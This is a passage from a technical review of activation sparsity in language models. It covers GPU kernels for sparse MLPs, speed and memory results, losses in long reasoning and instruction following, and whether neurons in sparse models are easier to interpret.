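This revived almost all the dead neurons, and each token still activated 29 neurons on average. NLL did not improve, so the dead neurons had probably done the model little harm, and the 0.4-point gain in accuracy may be noise.

The second remedy was to train for 5,000 steps without a penalty and then raise λ gradually over the next 5,000. This also prevented nearly all dead neurons, but the number of active neurons rose during training. Even with λ at 15 times the recommended value, the model ended with 108 active neurons, and a higher λ had made training unstable in early experiments. This schedule resembles converting a trained model to a sparse one, so reaching 99.5% sparsity may require a penalty from the start.

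### Which tokens and layers activate the most neurons

Unlike top-k masking, an L1 penalty lets the number of active neurons vary between tokens. Cetin and colleagues counted active neurons for about a million tokens in the 1.5-billion-parameter model at the recommended setting. Among common tokens, the ones with the fewest active neurons were parts of web links, such as "doi" and "nih", and the beginnings of contractions, such as "doesn", after which the next token is easy to predict. Tokens with the most included "Vermont", "Greeks" and "formaldehyde".

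The first tokens of a text also activated many more neurons than later ones. Cetin and colleagues suggest that the model uses more computation for tokens that carry a lot of information or have little context before them. Another possible reason is that attention gives the first tokens high weight, as in the TEAL tests.

The number of active neurons also varied by layer. It was lowest in the first two of the 28 layers and peaked around the sixth. Without a penalty, it peaked around the thirteenth, and with the strongest penalty it peaked twice, near the second layer and at the last. Within a layer, the token that activated the most neurons often activated more than ten times as many as the average token.

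### TwELL: packing the active neurons tile by tile

To skip inactive neurons, a GPU program needs a list of the active ones. The standard format, ELLPACK or ELL, stores one list per token with the non-zero values and their positions. But GPUs compute a large matrix product in separate tiles. In the code for these models, a tile covers 128 tokens and 256 neurons, so each token's 5,632 gate values come from 22 tiles, many of which the chip computes at the same time. Where a tile's values go in the token's list depends on how many values the other tiles contribute, so the program has to write all the gate values to memory first, zeros included, then read them back and pack them in a second pass. The extra memory traffic can cancel out the saving from skipping neurons.

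TwELL, short for tile-wise ELLPACK, gives each token a short list for every tile. Each list has 32 slots of 32 bits. The first slot holds the number of active neurons in the tile, and each of the others can hold one neuron's value and position. The program can pack a tile's values as soon as it has computed them, while they are still in fast memory on the chip. The 22 lists for one token take 2,816 bytes, a quarter of the space needed for all its gate values.

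The list overflows if a token activates more than 31 neurons in one tile. Cetin and colleagues put the chance of this at around 10⁻³⁴, which is about what one would get by assuming that all neurons are equally active and independent. Real activity is much less even. A token with 500 active neurons averages 23 per tile, so overflow is a realistic possibility for the tokens that activate the most neurons.

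Inference takes two GPU programs, or kernels. The first multiplies the tokens by the gate matrix G, applies ReLU and writes the TwELL lists. The second assigns a group of 32 threads to each token, and the group works through the token's lists as follows:

1. Read the next active neuron's value and position.
2. Read that neuron's row of U, multiply it by the token's input vector, and multiply the result by the gate value to get the neuron's activation.
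3. Read the neuron's column of V, multiply it by the activation, and add the result to the token's output.

Combining the multiplications by U and V in one kernel means that the GPU never has to write the activations to memory between them.

In this design, each token uses only its own active neurons, so U and V take about 119,000 multiply-adds per token instead of 23 million, whatever the batch size. This avoids the union problem, in which a batch needs every neuron that any of its tokens activates. If tokens activated neurons independently, 1,000 tokens that each activate 0.5% of the neurons would together need 99% of the layer.

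The second kernel, however, cannot use the GPU's fast matrix units. Like Park and colleagues' code, it also reads a neuron's weights again for every token that activates the neuron. For 2,048 tokens with 29 active neurons each, the reads total about 490 megabytes per layer, ten times the size of U and V. The GPU can serve many of the repeated reads from its cache, which is faster than main memory.

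### Results from 0.5 to 2 billion parameters

Cetin and colleagues trained four pairs of models, one in each pair with the penalty and one without, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They measured speed on Nvidia H100 GPUs with texts of 2,048 tokens. The changes in the table are relative to the dense ReLU model.

| Parameters | Accuracy, dense | Accuracy, sparse | Forward-pass speed | Energy per token | Training speed | Peak training memory |
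|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% | +17.0% | −11.8% | −1.5% | −19.2% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% | +18.1% | −14.6% | +7.1% | −25.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% | +18.8% | −15.0% | +11.6% | −28.1% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% | +20.5% | −17.0% | +21.9% | +22.3% |

The forward pass here means processing a whole text in parallel, as in prefill, so these figures say little about decode.

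The gains grew with model size, partly because the larger models were sparser. The average token activated 39 neurons per layer in the smallest model and 24 in the largest. Another likely reason is that the MLPs hold a larger share of the weights in the larger models. All four models have layers of the same width and differ only in depth, from 8 layers to 38. The matrix that turns the final vector into word predictions stays the same size, so the MLPs' share rises from 54% to 64%. Adding more layers cannot raise this share above 67%, so the trend may not continue at the same rate in much larger models.

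### Why over 99% sparsity adds only about a fifth to speed

U and V hold about 42% of the weights in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. If time were proportional to weights, skipping both entirely would make the model 1.7 times as fast. The largest speedup at any penalty was about 30%, even though the multiplications by U and V took almost no time at the strongest penalty. Skipping U and V therefore saves at most 23% of the forward pass time, once the time spent packing is included.

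The GPU spends the remaining time on the gate, which it still computes in full, and on attention and other operations. GPUs are also most efficient at dense multiplication, so U and V probably take a smaller share of the time than of the arithmetic. At the recommended setting, the forward pass takes 16% less time, about two thirds of the maximum saving.

Even at 98% sparsity, with 108 active neurons, the model with the penalty added later was only 1.9% faster than the dense model. Extending a straight line through the times for 29 and 108 active neurons puts the break-even point near 120, about 2% of the layer. This estimate is rough, but it is consistent with the ReLU model trained without a penalty, which ran slower with the sparse code than without it.

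Cetin and colleagues propose fine-tuning existing models so that they can use the kernels too. But the roughly 90% sparsity that ProSparse and TurboSparse reached would leave more than 500 of 5,632 neurons active. Lomeli and colleagues measured a 3.9-fold GPU speedup at 95% sparsity for an MLP with their low-parameter gate, but even that level would leave about 280 neurons active. At either level, the Sakana AI and NVIDIA kernels would probably slow the model down.

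The gate also explains why plain MLPs gained less. Cetin and colleagues trained a plain version with two matrices and 8,192 neurons per layer, which gave it the same number of parameters as the gated version. The GPU has to compute the first matrix in full, and that matrix is half of a plain MLP but a third of a gated one. At the recommended setting, sparsity made the plain version 11.2% faster and the gated one 17.9% faster. The plain version was faster to begin with, so the two sparse models ended up at nearly the same speed. Their accuracy was also nearly the same.

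### Sparse training

Sparsity also saves memory during training. The GPU has to keep the activations from the forward pass to calculate gradients afterwards, but it doesn't need to store the zeros. The gradients for inactive neurons are also zero, so the GPU can skip part of the gradient calculation.

Some tokens activate too many neurons for a short list, so the training code uses a hybrid format. It merges a token's TwELL lists into one list of up to 128 entries. Tokens with more than 128 active neurons go into an ordinary dense matrix, which has room for one eighth of the batch and is processed on the matrix units. Cetin and colleagues say the lists handle 99% of tokens. If the dense matrix fills up, the code drops the excess values and sets a flag so the training program can enlarge the storage and repeat the step.

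Sparsity settled after about a billion tokens, so the savings applied to nearly the whole run. In the smallest model, the overhead outweighed the savings. The 2-billion-parameter model used less memory per token, which made room for larger batches on each GPU and so raised its peak memory. Part of its 21.9% gain in training speed may come from these larger batches.

Training sped up more on Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, than on the H100. Dense multiplications took about twice as long on the RTX PRO 6000, while some of the sparse operations ran faster because it has more processors (188 compared with 114).

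Saving memory alone requires much less sparsity. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a format that uses one bit per activation to mark whether it is zero, and stores only the non-zero values. All multiplications stay dense, and with 16-bit numbers the format saves memory at any sparsity above about 6%. Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model with squared ReLU, has 93% sparsity without a penalty. The format reduced its memory use per token by 30% and added no more than 1% to the time at practical text lengths. The format doesn't yet support gated MLPs. Zhu and colleagues also claim that skipping weights does not carry over from inference to training, because different tokens activate different neurons. The Sakana AI and Nvidia results contradict this, though only for extremely sparse models.

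### Short training runs and no outside tests so far

The quality results come from short training runs. The largest model was trained on about 40 billion tokens, while Google trained Gemma-2 2B on 2 trillion, 50 times as many. A model that has learned more may need more active neurons per token, and a rise from 24 to 120 would remove most of the speedup.

The seven tasks are also a coarse measure. All are multiple-choice tests of common sense or school science. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, all eight models scored between 18.6% and 22.3%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Mean accuracy within 0.3 points is therefore weaker evidence of equal quality than it seems, and the rise in NLL suggests a small but real loss.

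Cetin and colleagues released the kernels as open-source code. As of early October 2026, there were no known independent tests of the kernels and no known adoption by other developers.

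## Capability losses that perplexity does not show

Most of the quality figures so far come from perplexity or multiple-choice tests, and neither requires the model to build on its own writing. To measure perplexity, an evaluation program feeds the model an existing text and records the probability the model assigns to each next token. The program always supplies the correct token next, even if the model would have picked a different one. In multiple-choice tests, the program usually calculates the probability the model assigns to each option and takes the most probable one as the answer, so sparsity affects the score only if it changes which option ranks first.

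When a model generates text, each token it picks becomes input for the tokens that follow, so one bad choice can spoil the rest of the answer. Suppose sparsity adds a 0.01% chance per token of a mistake that ruins the answer. The chance of avoiding such a mistake is then 99.99% for a one-token answer, 98% for 200 tokens, and only 37% for 10,000 tokens. Models sometimes correct their own mistakes, so the real decline may be slower.

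Perplexity is also an average over all tokens, so it can hide large errors on a few of them. A 1% rise in perplexity could come from making the right token 20 times less likely at one position in 300 and changing nothing elsewhere. A 10,000-token answer would contain about 33 such positions.

Results for Qwen3-8B with TEAL at 50% sparsity show how far the measures can diverge. The perplexity figure comes from *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), and the other two rows come from Kim and colleagues.

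| Test of Qwen3-8B | Dense | TEAL, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 8.99 | 9.75 |
| Six short-answer tests | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| Five reasoning tests, four requests at a time | 74.9% | 7.2% |

Xu and colleagues also propose a fix that adds a learned constant vector to the thresholded inputs. It lowered perplexity at 50% sparsity to 9.26, but they evaluated it, too, mainly with perplexity and short-answer tests. Batching contributes substantially to the collapse in the last row.

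### Loops on MATH500

Kim and colleagues tested four reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, often for thousands of tokens. They compared the dense models with versions made sparse by TEAL and by periodic top-k, their own method, which shares one set of neurons across a batch. The table gives results for MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems, with four requests at a time and a sparsity target of 50%. An answer counts as looping if at least 80% of its four-word sequences are repeats.

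| Model | Solved, dense | Solved, TEAL | Solved, periodic top-k | Looping, TEAL | Looping, periodic top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.8% | 11.2% | 71.0% | 96.8% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.0% | 5.4% | 38.8% | 99.2% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.6% | 2.8% | 61.0% | 98.8% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 4.4% | 61.6% | 96.4% | 4.6% |

One problem asked for the probability that the product of two dice rolls is a multiple of five. With TEAL, the model worked out the correct value, 11/36, then repeated it until it reached the length limit without giving a final answer.

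Kim and colleagues give no looping rates for the dense models, so the table has no baseline. The dense models probably did not loop often, because they solved 86% to 92% of the problems. All the tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and tends to produce more loops than random sampling. Every method might loop less with sampling.

Loops account for few of the failures with periodic top-k. The Llama model failed on 61% of the problems but looped on less than 4%. Most of its failures were wrong or unfinished answers, which a check for loops would miss.

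### Why TEAL collapsed in batches

TEAL normally chooses which activations to drop separately for each token. To make one choice for the whole batch, Kim and colleagues averaged the requests' activations and compared the average with TEAL's cut-offs, a procedure they attribute to the TEAL paper. Letting each request keep its own zeros would preserve single-request accuracy but give almost no speedup, because four requests together would need 92% of the weights by Lee and colleagues' measurements.

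The cut-offs come from single texts and may not suit averages across several texts. If the average is over signed values, positive and negative ones partly cancel. For independent, normally distributed activations, the average of four values has half the spread of a single value, so a cut-off meant to remove 50% of entries removes 82%. The real effect is probably smaller, because different texts share some strong activations. The same calculation turns a 40% target into 71%, yet at that target DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with TEAL still solved 90.8% of MATH500, only one point less than the dense model. Raising the target to 50% reduced the score to 11.2%, a drop that could not have been predicted from the result at 40%.

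To test their explanation, Kim and colleagues replaced top-k in their method with a fixed cut-off, and accuracy fell to 3.2% or less on every reasoning test. This result supports their explanation less than it seems to. Their method gives each neuron its highest score from any request in the batch, so adding requests can only raise the scores, and a fixed cut-off should have kept more neurons. But they report that it removed far too many, which suggests some other mismatch between the cut-off and the scores.

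The next table compares the two DeepSeek models on short-answer and reasoning tests at the 50% target. The reasoning tests are MATH500, three other sets of mathematics and science problems, and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

| Model and method | Short-answer tests | Reasoning, 1 request | Reasoning, 4 requests | Reasoning, 16 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, dense | 64.1% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
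| Qwen-7B, TEAL | 63.3% | 68.3% | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen-7B, periodic top-k | 63.6% | 55.0% | 54.0% | 52.5% |
| Llama-8B, dense | 72.6% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Llama-8B, TEAL | 71.7% | 63.5% | 10.4% | 1.3% |
| Llama-8B, periodic top-k | 71.9% | 37.6% | 34.5% | 31.2% |

The single-request column is the fairest test of TEAL because it involves no averaging across requests. In that column, TEAL lowered reasoning scores by 4.4 points with Qwen-7B and 7.8 points with Llama-8B, compared with less than one point on the short-answer tests. The reasoning losses are serious, but much smaller than the looping rates suggest.

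The contrast is greater for periodic top-k, which lost less than one point on the short-answer tests but 18 and 34 points on reasoning with one request. This is partly because it uses all neurons for the prompt and the first 64 tokens of the answer, so in ordinary use a one-word answer involves no sparsity. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that TEAL is better for single requests and at sparsity targets below about 40%. At equal targets, accuracy is also easier to preserve with periodic top-k, because it leaves attention dense and reduces the MLP's computation by only about 45%.

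Keeping the same neurons for many tokens causes much of the capability loss. When Kim and colleagues reselected the neurons at every second token, the MATH500 score rose from 71.0% to 88.2% for Qwen-7B and from 38.8% to 77.6% for Llama-8B. However, the models also computed every second token densely in this setting, which would remove most of the speedup, and Llama-8B still scored 13 points below its dense version.

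### Instruction following under an 8:16 pattern

Losses also appear in answers of a few hundred tokens. *Motivating Next-Gen Accelerators with Flexible N:M Activation Sparsity* (Alanova, Kazistova and colleagues, 2025) tested N:M patterns, a restricted form of top-k that divides the activations into blocks of M neighbouring values and keeps the N largest by magnitude in each block. Ordinary top-k can keep values anywhere in the vector.

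The eight values from the first section show the difference:

2.4, −0.2, 0.9, −1.6, 0.1, 0.6, −0.4, 1.3

Top-k with k = 4 keeps 2.4, −1.6, 1.3 and 0.9. A 2:4 pattern also keeps four values but must take two from each half, so it drops 0.9, the third largest in the first half, and keeps 0.6 from the second half. The dropped values make up 9% of the vector's squared length, compared with 5% under top-k.

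Larger blocks allow more choice in which values to keep. Out of 16 values, 2:4 and 8:16 both keep eight, but 2:4 allows 1,296 selections and 8:16 allows 12,870. These patterns are attractive because every block has the same number of non-zero values, which makes the work easier to organize in hardware. Commercial chips do not support them for activations, so Alanova and colleagues simulated them in software and did not measure speedups.

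They applied the patterns to the inputs of both attention and MLP matrices in four chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. With 8:16 and no correction, average accuracy on four short question-answering tests fell by 5.5% of its original value. They then tried several cheap corrections:

- A fixed shift subtracts a stored offset before the selection and restores it afterwards.
- A per-token shift does the same with the average of the current values.
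- Rescaling enlarges the remaining values to restore the original variance.
- A low-rank correction approximates the contribution of the dropped values with a smaller matrix.

The table compares the short-answer results with those on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. An answer counts as correct only if it follows every instruction in the prompt.

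| Correction, 8:16 pattern | Loss on short-answer tests, four models | IFEval, Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | – | 44.6% | 71.4% |
| Fixed shift | 0.6% | 30.0% | 51.9% |
| Per-token shift | 2.1% | 28.3% | 54.3% |
| Rescaling | 3.3% | 31.6% | 52.5% |
| Low-rank | 1.5% to 2.6% | 20.9% | 37.0% |

Alanova and colleagues report an IFEval loss of about 26%, which matches the result for Qwen with rescaling. Across both models and all four corrections, the loss ranges from 24% to 53%. In both models, the correction with the smallest loss on short answers did not have the smallest loss on IFEval.

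The short-answer averages somewhat understate the losses from sparsity because they include an 8.3% rise in Qwen's accuracy with the per-token shift, which offsets losses in the other models. Alanova and colleagues regard such gains as artefacts of particular datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B alone, they report losses of 6% to 8% with 8:16 sparsity, still far less than its loss of at least 29% on IFEval.

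One suggested explanation for the loss on IFEval is that errors build up over hundreds of generated tokens. The strict scoring may also contribute, since one missed instruction fails the whole prompt. The block pattern matters too. With 2:4 sparsity, Llama's best score was 22.4%, half the dense model's. The main IFEval results cover only 2:4 and one other block pattern, so they do not show how much of the loss would remain with ordinary top-k at 50% sparsity.

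### Reasoning models and the length limit

Szatkowski and colleagues tested reasoning using a top-p rule that chooses entries separately for each token, with no block pattern or shared selection. They compared Qwen3-4B Instruct, which answers directly, with Qwen3-4B Thinking, which reasons at length first.

On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, Thinking kept slightly more of its dense accuracy than Instruct as sparsity increased. Moderate sparsity slightly improved Thinking's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. But on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, Thinking lost accuracy faster than Instruct. These results come from one small model, but they suggest that long reasoning does not always make a model more sensitive to sparsity.

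Szatkowski and colleagues attribute the MMLU-Redux result to longer answers. Higher sparsity made answers longer, and more of them reached the maximum length, which was set by the available compute. An answer cut off before its conclusion normally counts as wrong, so the score probably overstates how much knowledge the model lost. A higher limit might let the model finish some of these answers correctly, but they would use more tokens and take longer. It would not help with loops, which can continue up to any limit.

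### When longer answers cancel the speedup

If sparsity lets a model generate each token S times as fast but makes its answers L times as long, the model finishes an answer S/L times as fast. A per-token speedup of 1.5 therefore disappears if answers become 50% longer.

A few loops can have the same effect. On an Nvidia H200 with four requests, periodic top-k made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 1.14 times as fast per token. Suppose the dense model's answers average 4,000 tokens and never loop. With periodic top-k, suppose 2.2% of answers loop until the 16,000-token limit that Kim and colleagues set, while the others stay at 4,000 tokens. The average length is then

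0.978 × 4,000 + 0.022 × 16,000 = 4,264 tokens

which is 6.6% longer. The speedup for complete answers is 1.14/1.066, or 1.07, so about half of the gain is gone. If 4.7% of answers looped, all of it would be gone.

Wrong answers reduce the benefit further. With four requests, the same model's average accuracy on the reasoning tests fell from 72.7% to 54.0%. Even if answers stayed the same length, the number of problems solved per hour would change by a factor of

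1.14 × 54.0/72.7 = 0.85

so the sparse model would solve 15% fewer problems per hour than the dense one. TEAL does better with a single request. It was 1.45 times as fast per token and reached 68.3%, which gives a factor of 1.36. A single user who can easily check the answers might accept that trade.

Tokens per second and multiple-choice scores don't measure how well a sparse model completes long tasks. A better test would give the sparse and dense models the same long tasks at the batch size planned for deployment, and record accuracy, average answer length, the share of unfinished answers and the time per solved problem. It should also include several sparsity levels, since TEAL went from almost no loss to near-total failure between 40% and 50% sparsity.

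### Model casting's losses by type of task

Model casting includes further training, so its losses may differ from those of TEAL and periodic top-k. Lomeli and colleagues cast a 0.81-billion-parameter model, and its average score over twelve tasks was 0.1 points below the SiLU baseline at a 75% sparsity target and 0.4 points below at 90%.

This model is too weak to be a good test of harder skills. Its SiLU version solved 6.7% of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval+, and the cast version at 90% solved three more, a difference of 1.8 percentage points.

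Qwen3-1.7B is more informative because it was more capable before casting. Casting it at 90% sparsity lowered its average score on the twelve tasks by 1.6 points, but the losses were uneven across tasks. The table groups the tasks by type and adds MMLU, which is not one of the twelve.

| Tasks | Original | SiLU, further training | Cast, 90% | Relative loss from casting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight multiple-choice tests | 58.7% | 58.7% | 57.5% | 2% |
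| Two tests of factual questions | 29.1% | 29.6% | 28.4% | 4% |
| Two programming tests | 47.4% | 31.9% | 27.9% | 13% |
| MMLU | 65.0% | 57.2% | 54.2% | 5% |

Casting raised the NLL by only 1.4% but lowered the programming score by 13%. The two programming tests account for about 40% of the total drop in scores on the twelve tasks. The further training had already reduced the programming score by a third, while the average of the eight multiple-choice tests stayed the same. Neither problem would have been noticeable from those eight tests alone.

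Most of the loss from casting appeared at the higher sparsity. Without the L1 penalty, sparsity was about 75%, and the cast Qwen3 lost 0.4 points on the twelve tasks and 1.2 points on HumanEval+, compared with 4.3 points at 90% sparsity.

Lomeli and colleagues also trained their 0.81-billion-parameter models to follow instructions and tested them on IFEval. The dense model followed every instruction in 22.9% of prompts. The cast model at 90% sparsity did so in 21.1%, a relative loss of 8%. With the low-parameter gate, the score was 19.2%, a relative loss of 16%. The 1.8-point difference for ordinary casting is about ten prompts, so it could be noise.

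Both losses are smaller than the 24% to 53% that Alanova and colleagues measured, even though 90% sparsity in the gate saves about 60% of the MLP's computation and an 8:16 pattern halves the computation for each matrix it covers. This supports training for sparsity rather than imposing it after training, but the comparison is rough because the cast models are much smaller and follow instructions poorly even when dense, and because Alanova and colleagues also made attention sparse.

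There is even less evidence on mathematics. Lomeli and colleagues conclude that casting does not measurably change chat behaviour, partly because six variants scored within 4.0 points of each other on a chat version of GSM8K. But they report a score of only 7.8% for a chat model on this test, so a 4-point difference could be about half of the model's score. They also did not test long reasoning, the kind of task on which TEAL and periodic top-k did worst.

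### Other capabilities

Tests of factual recall do not separate rare facts from common ones. After casting, Qwen3-1.7B scored 1.9 points lower on the trivia questions in TriviaQA and 0.5 points lower on questions that people had typed into a search engine. These averages could hide a larger loss on facts that the model saw only a few times in training. Such facts may be especially vulnerable if they depend on neurons that seldom activate, but these results are not enough to tell.

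The best evidence on long context comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues, who found a loss of 2% to 3.4% on two benchmarks when they combined Prox with sparse attention. Lomeli and colleagues trained their cast models on longer texts, but afterwards reported scores only on the same twelve short tasks.

The only results for a language other than English come from LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, which refines a whole answer over several steps instead of writing it token by token. Szatkowski and colleagues found that when they thresholded the product h, the model's critical sparsity was 69% on MMLU and on two Chinese exam benchmarks. When they thresholded all inputs, it was 63% on MMLU and 57% and 51% on the Chinese benchmarks, so Chinese may be somewhat more sensitive to sparsity. LLaDA also tolerated high sparsity in programming, with a critical sparsity of 81% on HumanEval when h was thresholded.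 It tolerated more sparsity than Llama models overall, so these figures may not apply to ordinary language models.

The main results of these studies do not cover calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) or whether sparsity changes which harmful requests a model refuses, though other researchers may have tested both. Alanova and colleagues say one reason to prefer methods without retraining is that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, but they did not check whether removing half of the activations weakens it too.

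## Are the neurons of sparse models easier to interpret?

A sparse model could be easier to interpret in three ways. There may be fewer neurons to inspect for each token. Each neuron may respond to one recognisable thing, so that a short description of it is accurate. Or a small circuit, a group of neurons that affect one another, may explain a particular prediction. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a token might activate only ten neurons, all of them polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. A circuit of twenty neurons might also produce the right verb form even if all twenty have unrelated functions in other sentences.

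Sparsity leaves fewer neurons to inspect, but the number left varies enormously. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained the small model in the last row of the table for interpretability research.

| Model | Active neurons per layer | Share of layer | Sparse layers | Active neurons per token in those layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B with half its neurons off | 7,168 | 50% | 32 | 229,000 |
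| Spark Transformer | 1,106 | 8% | 26 | 28,800 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 819 | 5% | 10 of 35 | 8,190 |
| Sakana AI and Nvidia, 1.5 billion parameters | 29 | 0.5% | 28 | 812 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8 | 0.1% | 5 | 40 |

The last model is the only one in which a person could comfortably look at every active neuron for a token. Cetin and colleagues call sparsity an "interpretable lens" on their models, but they mean the number of active neurons. They did not examine what any neuron responds to.

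### Why thresholding leaves a neuron's meanings mixed

Thresholding after training can only reduce the number of neurons to inspect, because it leaves the weights unchanged. A neuron's input weights determine which texts activate it, and a cut-off removes only the weak activations. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to chemistry and football, and weakly to legal text. After thresholding, it no longer responds to legal text and looks more specific, but it still responds to both chemistry and football. Circuits don't become simpler either, because a search for the neurons that matter would already have left out those with negligible effects. Cutting the list of active neurons to a readable length also does a lot of damage. When Ye and colleagues kept only ten activations in a layer, they lost most of its output.

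Even training a model to have fewer strong activations may not be enough to make its neurons easier to interpret. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) studies a model with SoLU, an activation function that discourages many neurons in a layer from being active at once. It reports that such models have more neurons that represent a single feature. But Korznikov and colleagues point out that SoLU only weakens activations, and that its developers warned this can hide polysemantic neurons instead of removing them.

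Relufication, model casting and training with an L1 penalty all change the weights, so they could in principle make neurons more specific.

### How the Sparse Transformer works

The Sparse Transformer has five layers and represents each token as a vector of 256 numbers. Korznikov and colleagues trained it on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. The model's plain MLP applies top-k masking after ReLU.

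They trained 35 versions on about 4.9 billion tokens each, combining seven widths (from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer) with k = 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit. Every 1,000 steps, they reset any neuron that was active on fewer than five in a million tokens, to prevent dead neurons.

The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer and k = 8. About 3.5% of its neurons were dead. Doubling the width at the same k raised this to 22.9%, which limits how much the layers can be widened without raising k, at least with this training method.

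### What the sparsity cost

The validation loss of the 35 models roughly followed a power law:

loss = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × k^−0.015

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. Going from k = 64 to k = 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, an increase of 3.2%. To cancel this, the layer has to become about 2.3 times as wide, since 0.015/0.038 is about 0.4 and 8^0.4 is 2.3. Taking the ends of the 95% intervals for the two exponents gives anything from 1.9 to 3.0. The formula is also slightly off for the main model, predicting a loss of 1.44 when the actual loss was 1.466. That error is about half the size of the effect of going from 64 to 8 active neurons.

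The factor of 2.3 understates the drawback of sparsity, because a model with k = 64 is already sparse. With no limit on active neurons, 1,024 neurons per layer were enough to match the main model's loss, so the Sparse Transformer needs eight times as many neurons as an ordinary dense model.

It also needs more arithmetic. To find the eight largest activations, it has to compute all of Kx, which takes 2.1 million multiply-adds per token and layer, compared with 0.5 million for the entire MLP of the dense model with equal loss. A predictor like Deja Vu's might reduce this, but without one, a developer who wanted less computation at inference would choose the dense model. Korznikov and colleagues are more optimistic and note that mixture-of-experts models routinely make their MLPs 8 to 64 times as wide without a proportional rise in computation. Their model gives up efficiency for the sake of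 interpretability, as do the models in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), which have most of their weights, rather than their activations, set to zero.

### AutoInterp scores

To test whether neurons have one meaning, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each of four models. For each neuron, GPT-4o-mini read the texts that activated it most strongly and wrote a description. It then used only that description to sort 20 new texts into ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. The AutoInterp score is the share it sorted correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

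| Model | Neurons per layer | AutoInterp score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer, k = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model scored 43% higher than the dense model with equal loss, and its margin above the chance level of 0.5 was three and a half times as large as the dense model's. Width may explain some of the difference, since wider dense models scored somewhat higher, though their intervals overlap. At equal width the gap was still 0.2, so most of the gain seems to come from sparsity.

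Korznikov and colleagues also examined the activations of 20 random neurons, four per layer, and found a recognisable subject for each. One responds to planning verbs, another to the moral at the end of a story, and another to loud noises. These labels fit the strong activations best. A neuron in the fourth layer responds to the point just before a story reveals something surprising, such as the colon in "something they had never seen before:". The same neuron responds at a tenth of its peak strength to the "it" in a sentence about a girl who didn't like a flickering light. The AutoInterp test chose active texts in proportion to activation strength, so weak responses like this one had little influence on the score.

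A high score also doesn't prove that a neuron has a single meaning. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, that scored 0.93 even though it responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. A description can be enough to sort most of the test texts if it covers both, or only the more common one.

### Circuits with a median of 12 neurons

Given the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the Sparse Transformer assigns a probability of 98% to "eat". Korznikov and colleagues ranked its neurons by their effect on this probability and built up a circuit, using two measures:

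faithfulness = P(eat) with only the circuit switched on / P(eat) in the full model

completeness = P(eat) with only the circuit switched off / P(eat) in the full model

A circuit of eleven neurons had a faithfulness of 0.96 and a completeness of 0.20, where a perfect circuit would have 1 and 0. Neurons in the first layer respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", and others in the first two layers respond to hunger or to a named character. Neurons in the last three layers promote verbs, including "eat". Setting the hunger neuron to −5 times its normal value made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely, so the label "hunger" appears to describe what the neuron does.

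They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. In total, 15 of the 16 circuits reached a faithfulness of 0.95 within 50 neurons, with a median of 12 and a range of 3 to 49. The completeness results were weaker. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but switching them off left 90% of the probability intact. Other neurons can evidently produce the same word, so the three explain only part of what the model does. With 20 neurons per circuit, 11 of the 16 reached a completeness of 0.2 or better.

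The median circuit size of 12 is hard to judge because Korznikov and colleagues report no circuit sizes for a dense model. A ten-token prompt can activate at most 400 neurons in the Sparse Transformer (eight in each of five layers for each token), so the search for a circuit starts with few candidates. The prompts were also easy, since the model assigned at least 80% probability to the target word in every case.

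### Squeezing a sparse layer into a dense one

In the same study, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP to reproduce the output of the Sparse Transformer's middle MLP with an eighth as many neurons (1,024). The dense MLP was fairly accurate, but its neurons were highly polysemantic. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a typical dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron combined body parts, verbs following "they", words following "together" and expressions of time.

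In the other direction, most of the signal from one sparse neuron went to only about 20 dense neurons. The mixing was also visible in the weights. A dense neuron's weights resembled a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons it combined (cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling).

Superposition predicts this result, and the experiment is more realistic than earlier demonstrations because the features were learned from text rather than chosen by the experimenters. The result also suggests a problem for efficiency methods that add no neurons. However, the dense layer was narrower and had no top-k limit, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

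### From 0.1% of neurons active to 5% or 50%

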